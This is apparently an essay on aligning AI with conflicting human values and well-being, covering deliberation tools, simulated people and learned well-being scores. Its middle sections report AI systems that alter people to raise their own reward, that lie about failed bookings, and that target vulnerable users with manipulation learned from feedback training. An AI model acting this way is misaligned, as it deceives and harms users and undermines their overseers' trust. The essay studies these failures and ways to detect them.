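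The election uses a rule that near-copies of a statement can't distort, so it avoids the problem that paraphrases cause for Borda count. The rule gives everyone an equal vote and ignores how strongly they feel. Tessler and colleagues defend this choice in their 2026 paper, arguing that comparing the strength of people's preferences is questionable and may reward anyone who exaggerates. Researchers tried several rules in an earlier version of the machine, from adding up everyone's approval to considering only the most dissatisfied person. The designer of a discussion therefore still has to choose among much the same rules, but the chosen rule now picks a statement for people to criticise instead of imposing an outcome on them.

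To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained the mediators and offered them a generous bonus for every statement that their group liked best. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a fairly modest lead over amateurs. Its statements were about a fifth longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised people's opinions.

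People's criticisms improved the statements. Across the experiments, 64% to 68% of people preferred the revised statement to the first one. They might have liked it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers also had the machine write new statements without seeing the criticisms. People ranked these lower than the statements that used their criticisms.

People's opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of people on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group that splits four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides usually shifts the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one person changing sides in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

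In another experiment, people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, and agreement didn't rise. The group statements therefore had an effect that reading opinions alone didn't. But the people in that experiment never talked to one another, so the result doesn't show that the machine works better than a conversation. Opinions also converged when people preferred a human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from private mediation, whether by a person or a machine.

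The researchers then measured where each statement fell between the majority's view and the minority's. Minorities made up 29% of people on average and had 29% of the influence on the first statements, which rose to 36% after the criticisms. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that the machine simply sides with the majority. But the 36% came out of the procedure without anyone deciding that it was the right amount of influence for a minority, and people who object to fixed weights could reasonably object to that as well.

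In 2023 the researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who roughly matched the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions about Brexit didn't change. The researchers looked for evidence that slanted statements had caused such shifts and found none.

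These results about politics are encouraging, but they may not apply to the bakery dispute. Nobody in the experiments had to give anything up by endorsing a statement. The father and daughter could both endorse "We want her to be fulfilled and him to be secure" and be no closer to deciding who pays the mortgage. They also can't use the machine to find out whether the bakery is likely to make money. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine doesn't inform people and depends on them being informed already.

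Other critics question the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. A system that rewards agreement may lead people to drop objections they should have pressed. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. This matters more in a family than in a citizens' assembly. The father may think a statement is fair and still need to hear from his daughter, in person, that she isn't leaving *him*. The 2026 paper accepts that people who never meet may not build the trust and empathy they would face to face.

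Discussion can also produce general principles for an AI system instead of a statement on one question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two examples. They say Collective Constitutional AI reconciles people's differences through agreement, while the moral graph of Klingefjord and colleagues does so through moral reflection. Both aim to produce standards for an assistant's behavior, which it can follow while it learns what each user wants. The difficulty Gabriel noticed in ethics documents applies here too. The father and daughter may both vote for "respect family commitments" but disagree about whether paying his mortgage is one.

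### Hibbard's simulated society

In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard bases his plan for learning about conflict through simulation on a theory of consciousness. Animal brains have a mechanism that handles delayed rewards only when the delay is short and predictable. If the daughter apologises to her father and he forgives her three months later, this mechanism can't connect the two events. Hibbard thinks consciousness is a simulator that solves this problem, because the daughter can imagine the apology and the forgiveness seconds apart.

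Hibbard expected machines to do this on an enormous scale. A person can know about 200 others well, but a machine that served the whole internet might know billions. It could then model their interactions in detail, whereas sociologists and economists have to rely on statistics. Better simulations would help the machine predict what makes people happy, which would bring it more reward, so it would learn to keep improving them. Hibbard thought this was safe because the machine's interest in good simulations would come from its interest in human happiness. But he warned that detailed knowledge of people would let machines manipulate society in ways that humans could never understand.

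The machine can't learn from simulation which outcomes are good, so Hibbard relied on well-meaning human teachers for that. He compared the machine's built-in concern for happiness to people's innate emotions about food and warmth. Students learn new emotions from the ones they were born with and learn to balance them, and he expected the machine to do the same.

Gabriel asks who the moral expert teaching a machine would be, and how anyone should decide. Kind experts can take opposite sides in a family's quarrel, so goodwill isn't enough to choose between them. A panel of experts would be less one-sided, but its members would first have to settle their own disagreements by a vote or a discussion.

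Simulated agreement might work better. The machine could test thousands of proposals on its models of the father and daughter, and keep the ones that both models accept. This would give it a signal for ranking ways to resolve the conflict, without depending on what a teacher thinks of families. The method would work only if the models accept what the real people would accept. Hibbard's paper doesn't suggest it, though it would fit his scheme quite well.

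### How good are simulated people?

*Generative Agents* (2023) put 25 characters controlled by a language model into a simulated town and let them interact for two days of game time. The characters spread news, and the share of pairs who knew each other rose from about 17% to 74%. This is a small version of what Hibbard imagined. But the characters were fictional, so nobody could compare their behavior with that of real counterparts.

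Later researchers have modelled real people from what they say about themselves, and tested the models on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. People don't always give the same answer twice, so a model can't be expected to predict every answer. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that models built from interviews predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people repeated their own. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, such a model predicts 68% of all their answers.

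Accuracy on individual questions varies widely around the average. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports accuracy by question for the language model GPT-4o. The simulations predicted people's answers correctly 75% of the time on school prayer, but only 33% of the time on spending on space exploration, which is about as good as guessing at random among that question's three answers. A system that negotiates on the daughter's behalf would need to distinguish its more reliable predictions about her from those that are little better than guesses.

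Models of whole groups can also look more accurate than they are. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* tests a model that predicts how groups of people answer surveys, without interviewing anyone. On new questions from a familiar kind of survey, about 4.5 people in every 100 would have had to change their answers for its prediction to be exactly right. Using the national figure instead gave an error of about 5.6 in 100. The model is better, but most of its apparent accuracy comes from groups tending to answer much like the country as a whole, which is little help in predicting how one particular father would answer.

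An AI system can also represent someone in a discussion. Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025 that such a representative is faithful if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with the person present. They found that language models could approximate this after some training. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on a public website, where an AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. While the user is away, the agent can join discussions, write an opinion, propose a group statement and rank everyone else's proposals.

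The agents' opinions were too much alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.745 when agents wrote them from their notes, and 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users about the topic. In the worst case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents run by outsiders, presumably with a wider range of language models, wrote opinions that were just as similar. Longer notes didn't help. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the language model's own view of the topic instead of the user's.

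The comparison isn't perfect, because only 33 of the opinions followed an interview on the topic, and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual views. But if the suspicion is right, it is a serious problem for simulated agreement. Suppose 60 people out of 100 favour one plan and 40 favour another, and a language model's answers favour the first. If those answers replace the views of half the people on each side, the simulation shows 80 in favour of the first plan and 20 against. The system would report a broad consensus after counting half of the second plan's supporters as supporters of the first. A simulated father who is as reasonable as the language model will probably accept the part-time bakery, even if the real father would not.

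Low and colleagues let users correct what their agents had said, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had given an opinion through the site's own system ever revised one. Many of the other 83 may never have looked, so we can't assume they were satisfied. A correction also changes only what the agent says in future, so mistakes in earlier discussions stay there unless the user finds them.

The researchers also compared ten ways of writing a group statement, using two language models as judges. Asking for a specific statement produced the most practical proposals, but it was less clear whether these still represented people. One judge rated the specific statement as more representative than an ordinary summary in 26% of the comparisons it could decide, and the other did so in 87%. When AI judges disagree this much, it makes sense to ask people directly whether a statement represents them.

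### What would make a resolution right?

Suppose a system proposes that the daughter open the bakery part-time and keep paying the mortgage for its last two years, after which she can do as she likes. If she and her father both accept this after hearing the alternatives, they have a good reason to go ahead. They have more information about their lives than any model has, and each has made a promise that the other can rely on.

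Consent can still go wrong. If the father would lose his house next month without a deal, he may accept terms he thinks are unfair. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to having less. For example, the daughter may agree to stay at the tax office because nobody in her family has ever run a business and she assumes people like her don't. The father and daughter also can't consent on behalf of the friend who was going to share the rent.

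The system could also check whether they still endorse the arrangement a year later, once they know how it turned out. Gabriel would like principles for AI to pass this sort of test, so that people still support them after seeing them in practice. This check would catch a bargain that the father accepted in a panic and came to resent. However, people get used to things. If the daughter would be glad of her choice a year later whether she left for the bakery or stayed at the tax office, her approval can't show which choice was better. A system that aimed only for later approval could also try to produce it by changing her.

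Predicting what people would agree to takes the least effort, and is sometimes the only option. No agreement covers everything that might happen, and the father may be in hospital when a decision about the house comes up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could then follow the terms people would have agreed to. But the chance of error grows quickly with the number of people who have to agree. If a system is right about each person nine times out of ten, and its mistakes are independent, it is right about all five members of a group only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

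Predictions based on people's present opinions also leave out how discussion would have changed those opinions. People who used the Habermas Machine said their view had moved towards the group's in 30% of discussions. Even a correct prediction doesn't commit the person to what it predicts. If a system tells the daughter that a simulation of her agreed to stay at the tax office, she can fairly answer that she herself didn't agree.

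Prediction is therefore better for finding proposals than for approving them. The Habermas Machine works roughly this way. It uses predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show people, then lets them vote and object. A system could search for possible bargains in simulation, present the most promising ones to the father and daughter, and let them decide. If they can't agree, someone still has to decide what happens. The daughter probably has the right to choose her own job, but if she promised to help with her father's mortgage, he might have a claim to some compensation.

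They may also agree on something that turns out to be a mistake. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal. A family can make similar mistakes on a smaller scale, so the system should favour bargains that people can reopen. For the bakery, that would mean a one-year lease instead of a ten-year one, and a set date for the father and daughter to talk again.

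## Keeping the system from changing people to fit its measure

Suppose the daughter opens the bakery part-time, and a designer rewards an AI system based on how satisfied she says she is. The system can raise her score by improving her circumstances, such as by finding her a cheaper flour supplier. It can also change her instead, by persuading her to expect less from life, which earns the same reward and may be easier.

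A machine that is rewarded when people express happiness may alter people so that they express more of it. Hibbard describes this problem in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, where he discusses the technical plan from his first article, published in 2001. In his example, a machine earns reward by doing useful work for someone, then performs brain surgery on that person so that the reward keeps coming whether it helps or not. Hibbard (2012) also revisited the plan in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He had repeated it in later papers, and by 2008 it had become a proposed social contract requiring any mind much more intelligent than a normal human to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds.

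Here the machine may classify everyone correctly, and the person it has altered may be sincere. In the smiley-face dispute, by contrast, the worry was that a machine would count the wrong things as happy people.

### Asking people as they are now

In Hibbard's corrected design, simulations of people as they are today rate possible futures. He first considers asking the predicted daughter in each future to rate her recent experience, but her answer would come from whoever the system had turned her into. The daughter as she is today rates that future instead.

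A separate system builds the model of her beforehand by watching people deal with simple assistants, each of which knows only one person. This first system takes no actions of its own, so it has no way to push people's values around while it is learning them. The acting system then shows the model of today's daughter an interactive simulation of a possible future, lets her explore it, and asks for a rating. In simplified form, the value of an action is

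Σ *P*(*z*) × (1/*N*) × Σ *u*(*d*, now, *z*).

Here *P*(*z*) is the probability that the action leads to future *z*, *N* is the number of people, and *u*(*d*, now, *z*) is the rating that person *d*, as they are now, gives to *z*. The outer sum runs over futures and the inner one over people. The faulty design had *z* in place of "now", so it used the rating each person would give as they would be in that future.

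Suppose the system could keep the daughter at the tax office by spending a year showing her nothing but stories of bankrupt bakers. By the end, she would be so relieved to have a salary that she'd rate her life 0.9. If she were shown that future today, she would rate it 0.3. She would rate honest help with the part-time bakery 0.6, both now and later. The system would therefore choose the manipulation if it went by her later values (0.9 to 0.6), but the bakery if it went by her present ones (0.6 to 0.3).

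Now suppose she could spend a year at a baking school abroad. It sounds cold and lonely to her today, and she rates it 0.4. Afterwards she would care about things she can't yet taste, and would rate it 0.8. She would rate staying home 0.6 both now and later. A system that used her present values would keep her at home, while one that used her later values would send her to the school, which many people would think was the better choice.

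A compromise between the two selves doesn't help. Let *w* be the weight on her later self. The manipulation wins when 0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) > 0.6, and the school wins when 0.8*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) > 0.6. Both conditions simplify to *w* > 0.5, so any weight that approves the school also approves the manipulation.

People would approve of many good changes before going through them. They sign up for courses because they expect to change, and a woman who values learning will rate the school more highly for that reason. The hard cases are changes whose point she can't yet see. A better simulation would help her somewhat, but Hibbard accepts that looking at a future is less accurate than living in it. The school and the stories differ in how they change her, which the four ratings don't show. At the school she can argue with her teachers and go home if she hates it, while the stories work by hiding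 the bakers who did well.

### Updating the values

Relying on judges from one fixed date has another drawback, because people's values change for good reasons. Hibbard asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He thinks a system that serves outdated values is a bigger risk than one whose goals change, so he has the system relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step.

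Suppose the system relearns the daughter's values every January. If it plans with the update in mind, the original problem returns, because it gains by making her easier to please before January. If it plans only with today's values, it has a reason to prevent the update, because the update would switch it to a goal it doesn't currently have.

Hibbard proposes letting the values update but giving no credit for actions that raise ratings by changing the raters. For each past action, the system compares how people would have rated everything that has happened since, using the values they held just before the action, with how they rate the same events using their later values. If the later ratings are higher, the action gets a value of 0.

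He offers three versions of the test. Suppose the differences are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 at times 1, 2 and 3 after the action. The strictest version rejects the action because one difference is positive. A milder version uses the average, which is 0, and accepts the action. The third multiplies each difference by the time since the action, so that lasting changes count for more. The sum is then 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.3, and the action passes. If the same differences had come in the opposite order, the sum would be +0.3, and the action would fail.

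The bankrupt bakers fail the test, since 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, but so does the baking school, at 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Because the test compares before with after, it also counts against the system changes that would have happened anyway, such as the daughter mellowing with age. And because the system learns from its own record, it may have to manipulate somebody before it learns that manipulation is not rewarded.

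### Contentment without hope

Present values are a poor safeguard if something has already distorted them. In a fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the theorist Jon Elster used this story to illustrate one kind of *adaptive preference*, in which people stop wanting what they can't have. On his account, this happens below awareness, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

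According to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Elster objected that such preferences aren't autonomous. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with people who deny themselves things because they have had so little. Nussbaum (2001) examined how this problem affects women in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* discusses it among young people who had rejected higher education, and reports that Sen and Nussbaum both concluded that deprivation is likely to distort how people assess their own well-being. Sen and Nussbaum therefore want to consider what people have *reason* to value as well as what they do value.

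For example, two women might work at neighbouring desks in a tax office. One still hopes to leave and open a bakery, and she rates her life 5 out of 10. The other gave up hope of leaving years ago and rates hers 7. A system that helps the less satisfied person first would help the one who still hopes. But it could also raise her score to 7 by letting someone else take the lease on the bakery and waiting for her to give up too. It could do this without surgery or lies, so a designer who checked only for false statements would miss it.

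So the second woman's 7 may be good evidence of how content she is but weak evidence that nothing better is open to her. Judging futures by her present values doesn't correct this, because if she has talked herself out of wanting a bakery, she will give a low rating to a future in which she has one.

One objection is that somebody then has to tell a contented woman that she is wrong about her own life, which is paternalistic. It is also easy to abuse, since anyone who dislikes another person's choice can call it adaptive. Besides, adapting is often sensible. A violinist with arthritis who learns to love singing in a choir has not deceived herself. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational, and proposes using the person's own appraisal to separate good adaptive preferences from bad ones.

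This suggests that the system should offer the woman a real chance to leave, perhaps a month's trial with her job held open, and ask her what she thinks about having stopped wanting one. If she still prefers the tax office, the system should leave her alone. The decision stays hers, and the system learns more than it would from another survey. But her appraisal has a weakness, because a system that can change what she wants may also be able to change what she thinks about wanting it.

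### Eight ways to choose the judge

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her later satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. She ends up eating badly, but she is truly satisfied and approves of how the assistant influenced her. When she made the request, she would have been horrified by this outcome.

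Carroll and colleagues model such cases mathematically. An ordinary model of a decision problem has one reward function. In their model, a person has several possible "cognitive states", each with its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person between them. If no single plan is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the mathematics alone doesn't determine what the AI should do. They also show that the same numbers can describe both an influence that looks sinister and one that looks welcome, much as the bankrupt bakers and the baking school lead to the same condition on *w*.

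They then compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts.

| Whose values judge | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Their values at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the incentive is even stronger |
| Their values at the start | The system can lock those values in, or make the later person miserable |
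| The values they would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve on those values, and may still influence them badly |
| Their values at each moment, with a ban on altering how those values develop | Often the system may do nothing at all |
| Their values now, with no thought for later steps | The system is less capable and can still influence people |
| One set of values that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and the system may still move people away from it |
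| Every set of values they could come to have, each of which must rate the plan at least as high as inaction | Often only inaction passes |

Their main result is that each of these rules either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. The last rule, which is their own proposal, picks from the plans that pass one that can't be improved for one set of values without a loss for another. It would block the manipulation of the daughter, but if inaction means staying put at 0.6, it would also block the baking school, because her present self rates the school at 0.4.

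The third row shows a weakness in Hibbard's remedy. A system that judges outcomes by people's present values gains nothing directly by changing those values, but it may still change people while pursuing another goal. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he hates the life once he has it. Relearning people's values may not help either, because once the system has settled someone into a set of values, that person may just ask to keep them.

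Having the system plan less far ahead can stop it from changing someone's values, but it isn't a reliable fix because it encourages other kinds of influence. Suppose the daughter's monthly satisfaction will stay at 6 if the system leaves her values alone. Changing them would give her one bad month at 2, followed by 7 a month from then on. After *n* months the change is ahead when 2 + 7(*n* − 1) > 6*n*, or *n* > 5, so a system that plans only three months ahead leaves her values alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where there are two possible sets of values and the change can't be reversed. But a recommender that optimizes only for the next click doesn't account for the trust that clickbait later loses.

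Their examples are tiny and assume that the AI knows everyone's reward function. That is enough to show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose values count. That seems fair, although a friend who helps the daughter usually isn't rewarded according to how satisfied she says she is.

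### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn such influence when their training rewards users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

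In the conversations, users talked about personal problems, booked travel, asked whether to try something harmful, or discussed politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. Most conversations were one or two exchanges long, so the model didn't need to plan far ahead.

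In that first experiment, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made only some users vulnerable in the conversations about personal problems. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from hints in their background descriptions, even when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

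The safeguards worked less well than the researchers expected. Mixing in standard safety examples made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking conversations, the resulting model no longer lied about successful bookings and steered users away from booking, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the test scores without removing the harm.

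When Williams and colleagues had the model reason in a private scratchpad, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect what actually produces a reply, so it doesn't prove that the model intended to manipulate anyone. But a designer can't treat a system's stated concern for happiness as evidence that it is making people happier.

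No real people took part, and the researchers concede that some of their simulated users were unrealistic. They argue that the problem would arise even if only a few real users gave feedback like this. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small. The flattering GPT-4o update makes the basic worry about ratings much less hypothetical. But OpenAI described flattery of users in general, so we can't tell from this episode whether a deployed model would single out vulnerable users.

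### Signs that the system is changing people

Before the system acts, a designer can record what people think of the outcomes it might bring about, then ask them about the same outcomes later. This uses Hibbard's comparison to prompt an investigation instead of as a rule. If the daughter rated a life at the tax office 0.3 in January and rates it 0.9 in December, somebody should find out why. The change may have an innocent cause, such as a much better boss.

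To separate the system's influence from ordinary change, the designer needs to compare its users with people who don't use it. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference from how people's values would have developed if the system had done nothing. Suppose 200 people want to start a business, and a random half of them get the system. If 40 of those 100 still want to a year later, against 70 of the other 100, the system has probably discouraged about 30 people. That could be good advice, since many small businesses fail, but the designer now knows there is an effect to explain.

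If nearly everyone who uses the system ends up with wishes that are easier to satisfy, the system may be lowering their hopes to raise its score, because honest information should leave some people wanting things that are harder to get. Another warning sign is satisfaction that rises while people's work, health and friendships stay the same, especially if it rises soon after an option disappears.

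Average scores can hide this behaviour when it affects few users. If the system mistreats only 2% of users, a random check of 50 conversations has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing all of them. Williams and colleagues compared the model's replies to nearly identical users who differed in character. Designers can do the same by changing one detail, such as how lonely the user sounds, and checking whether the advice changes. They should test the kinds of conversation used in training, because general tests may lack the cues that trigger the bad behaviour. People also need to read some of the replies, since the language models used as judges sometimes missed the subtler manipulation.

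Finally, someone other than the system can show the daughter the record of what it did and ask whether she minds. She may well be grateful to learn that it sent her to a baking school because she'd probably come to love it. But if she learns that it hid every successful baker in the county from her for a year, she will probably want to reconsider the tax office.

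## Testing whether a system has learned what people mean

An AI system can leave people's values alone and still be wrong about them. Suppose it predicts that the daughter would rate her life 7 if she opened the bakery part-time. Before she relies on that number, she needs some reason to trust the system's predictions about people like her. Four checks would supply most of it:

- The system predicts the judgements of people whose answers it didn't see in training.
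- Its predictions hold up in different countries and social groups.
- It preserves people's disagreements instead of reporting an average.
- The people its actions affect are later better off, by standards they accept.

A system that has only memorised answers will fail on new people, but one that does well on them overall can still fail a small group. If it is right for 90% of the majority and 30% of a minority that makes up 5% of the population, its overall accuracy is still 87%.

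Averages hide disagreement in a similar way. Suppose half of all people would rate a plan 2 and half would rate it 8. Predicting 5 for everyone is too high by 3 for half of them and too low by 3 for the rest, so it has no bias on average but is wrong for everyone. Predicting 8 for everyone is right for half of them and wrong by 6 for the rest, so the average size of the error is also 3. Many training methods square the errors before averaging them, and the average is then 9 for predicting 5 and 18 for predicting 8. These methods therefore push the system towards predicting 5, even though nobody would give the plan that rating.

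The mistake also affects decisions. If everyone would rate a second plan 6, a system that predicts 5 for the first plan will choose the second for everybody. A system that predicted each group's rating separately could give the first plan to the people who would rate it 8 and the second to everyone else, raising the average rating from 6 to 7.

A system that perfectly predicts what pleases people can still act badly, for example by flattering them. Testers therefore also have to check whether people are better off after it acts, by standards those people accept. Otherwise, a designer who cared only about income could judge the daughter worse off for working at a bakery she loves.

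### Scores learned from text

A *well-being function* gives every situation a number for how good it is for people. It is a utility function that a machine learns from examples. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues trained language models to produce one from short written scenarios.

Researchers built a dataset of about 23,000 pairs of scenarios by asking online workers to write the pairs and say which scenario was more pleasant for the person in it. In one pair, someone goes on a first date, and their mother insists either on getting texts throughout or, worse, on coming along. The workers judged from the point of view of a typical American. Other workers then ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers threw out those that caused substantial disagreement.

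The workers supplied only rankings, so training had to find scores that fit them. The usual method applies the choice rule from the Sunday-opening example, with consistency fixed at 1, and adjusts the scores to make the workers' rankings as probable as possible.

The researchers then checked whether the scores put new pairs in the right order. They described the models' performance as low but promising across the whole dataset, which also covers topics such as justice and duty. Language models have improved greatly since then, so that assessment is out of date. But testing a better model on the same pairs would still cover only questions on which people mostly agree.

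An AI safety textbook's section on happiness gives an example of such a function's output. A train is heading for three people, and the narrator can pull a lever to make it hit one person on another track instead. The function scores the scenario −4.6 if the narrator pulls the lever and −7.9 if the narrator doesn't. If these scores use the training rule's scale, the gap of 3.3 means the model gives a 96% chance that a rater would find the first version more pleasant. The textbook concludes that, according to this function, pulling the lever increases well-being.

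The training data do not fully support that conclusion. The workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were for the person in them, and the narrator here isn't on either track. The scores may largely reflect how awful it would be to stand next to the lever. The textbook also gives a score of −6 for touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger, though that score may be only an illustration. By these scores, an electric shock is worse than a train hitting somebody. That makes some sense if the scores describe the narrator's experience, but not if they are meant to add up everyone's.

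The two scores also leave out how each of the four people on the tracks would fare, so nobody could use them to apply maximin. They don't show how many people think it wrong to sacrifice one person for three, either. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately kept ambiguous moral dilemmas out of their data, so even high accuracy on their test wouldn't be a reason to trust the function's scores for trolley problems.

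The zero point is arbitrary as well, because adding 10 to every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged. This matters for one use the textbook suggests, penalising an AI agent for any action whose score falls below a threshold. The scores don't show where harm begins, so somebody has to choose the threshold by looking at examples.

The test has obvious gaps when measured against the four checks. It used new scenarios, but not necessarily the judgements of new people. The data came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The researchers did estimate how often annotators in India agreed with the rankings. That is a sensible start, but agreement about clear cases doesn't show how well a model would predict Indians' judgements where cultures differ.

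### Scores learned from video

Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) did something similar in *How Would The Viewer Feel?* with silent video clips about 14 seconds long. They built two datasets that treat disagreement in opposite ways.

For the first dataset, about 13 people watched each of 61,046 clips and reported which of 27 emotions it most strongly evoked. The researchers kept the whole spread of answers and trained models to reproduce it, which is a real advance on discarding disagreement. But their accuracy measure ignores most of that spread. A model is counted as correct if its top prediction is among the three emotions people reported most. If half the viewers felt amused and half felt afraid, a model that was certain everyone would be amused would still be counted as correct. By this measure, the best model was correct for 68.9% of clips, compared with 35.7% for always answering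 "amusement".

For the second dataset, nine people compared pairs of clips and said which was more pleasant. The researchers kept a pair only if eight or nine of them agreed. If people are evenly split about a pair, the chance that at least eight of nine raters agree is 20 in 512, or about 4%, so this rule removes almost all such pairs. If 80% of people prefer the first clip, the pair survives about 44% of the time, and the preference then looks nearly unanimous in the data.

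On the remaining pairs, the best model chose the more pleasant clip 86.7% of the time. It put lists of three or four clips in exactly the right order only 44.6% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Those are good results for 2022, but we can infer very little from them about how a model would do when the father and daughter disagree.

A side result bears on Hibbard's plan to recognise happiness from its outward signs. When the researchers used only the joy viewers reported to predict which clip people would find more pleasant, they were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Using all 27 reported emotions raised the figure to 89.6%. So a system that measured only joy, even perfectly, would have missed most of what made one clip more pleasant than another.

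Mazeika and colleagues caution that their raters may not represent different cultures, that the data don't show how any individual would feel, and that people shouldn't use the data in deployed systems.

### Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

Researchers have since tested whether language models can predict how people judge their own lives. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used World Values Survey data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. They gave four language models up to 46 facts about each person, such as income, health, religion and trust in government, and asked how satisfied that person was with life from 0 to 10. They then compared the predictions with the people's own answers.

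The language models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for two standard regression methods, which fit a formula to survey answers. The regressions had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to four fifths of the sample and tested them on the rest, but gave the language models nobody's life satisfaction score. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether language models can replace a survey, but it can understate how much they have learned about life satisfaction.

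All the methods did worst on people at the ends of the scale, especially those who rated their lives 4 or below, and the problem was worst among the language models. A system meant to help the least satisfied people first would therefore be least reliable for them.

The language models also underestimated the differences between countries. After the researchers adjusted for people's circumstances, life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models mostly put every country within half a point of the United States. They missed the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and placed Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe only a little below average. They made these errors even when they were given the country's name.

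Pataranutaporn and colleagues blame the models' errors partly on training text that comes mostly from rich countries with good internet access, since errors were larger in poorer and less connected countries. They also think the models rely on how words are associated in text. The models overestimated the importance of education and democracy, which people write about a lot, and underestimated the importance of feeling free to run one's own life. In one experiment, the researchers gave the models fake findings about how happiness is affected by made-up things, such as listening to unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion. Three of the four models then gave intermediate scores to phrases worded partway between those in the findings, although no text they had been given covered those phrases.

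The researchers also tried a simple correction, telling one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that average life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is usually lower than elsewhere. Its predictions for four African countries moved in the right direction, but not far enough, and its errors for other countries changed too. A designer who corrects the predictions for one group therefore has to retest the predictions for all other groups.

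### Newer models, narrower answers

In September 2026, Powdthavee ran a larger version with six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, covering 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories (*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, 2026). Earlier studies had shown that language models' answers vary less than people's, so Powdthavee mainly tested whether the models still get right which income groups' answers vary most.

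The new models' answers did vary too little. Among people at the same income level, the typical spread of real answers was 2.17 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The models' answers had a spread of between 0.86 and 1.64, which is 24% to 60% less. (The human figure also puts the 2025 errors in perspective. If answers followed a bell curve with that spread, someone who knew only people's incomes, and guessed the average for each income level, would be wrong by roughly 1.7 points. The 2025 models knew far more and did about as well.)

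The models did better on the main question. Poorer people's answers vary more than richer people's, and all six models broadly reproduced this pattern, though none matched it exactly. To compare the patterns, Powdthavee divided each model's spread at each income level by that model's own average spread. If the real spreads in two groups are 3 and 2, a model that gives 1.5 and 1 has halved both but kept their proportions. In the poorest group, the real spread was about 45% above the human average, and Claude Sonnet 5's was about 58% above its own average.

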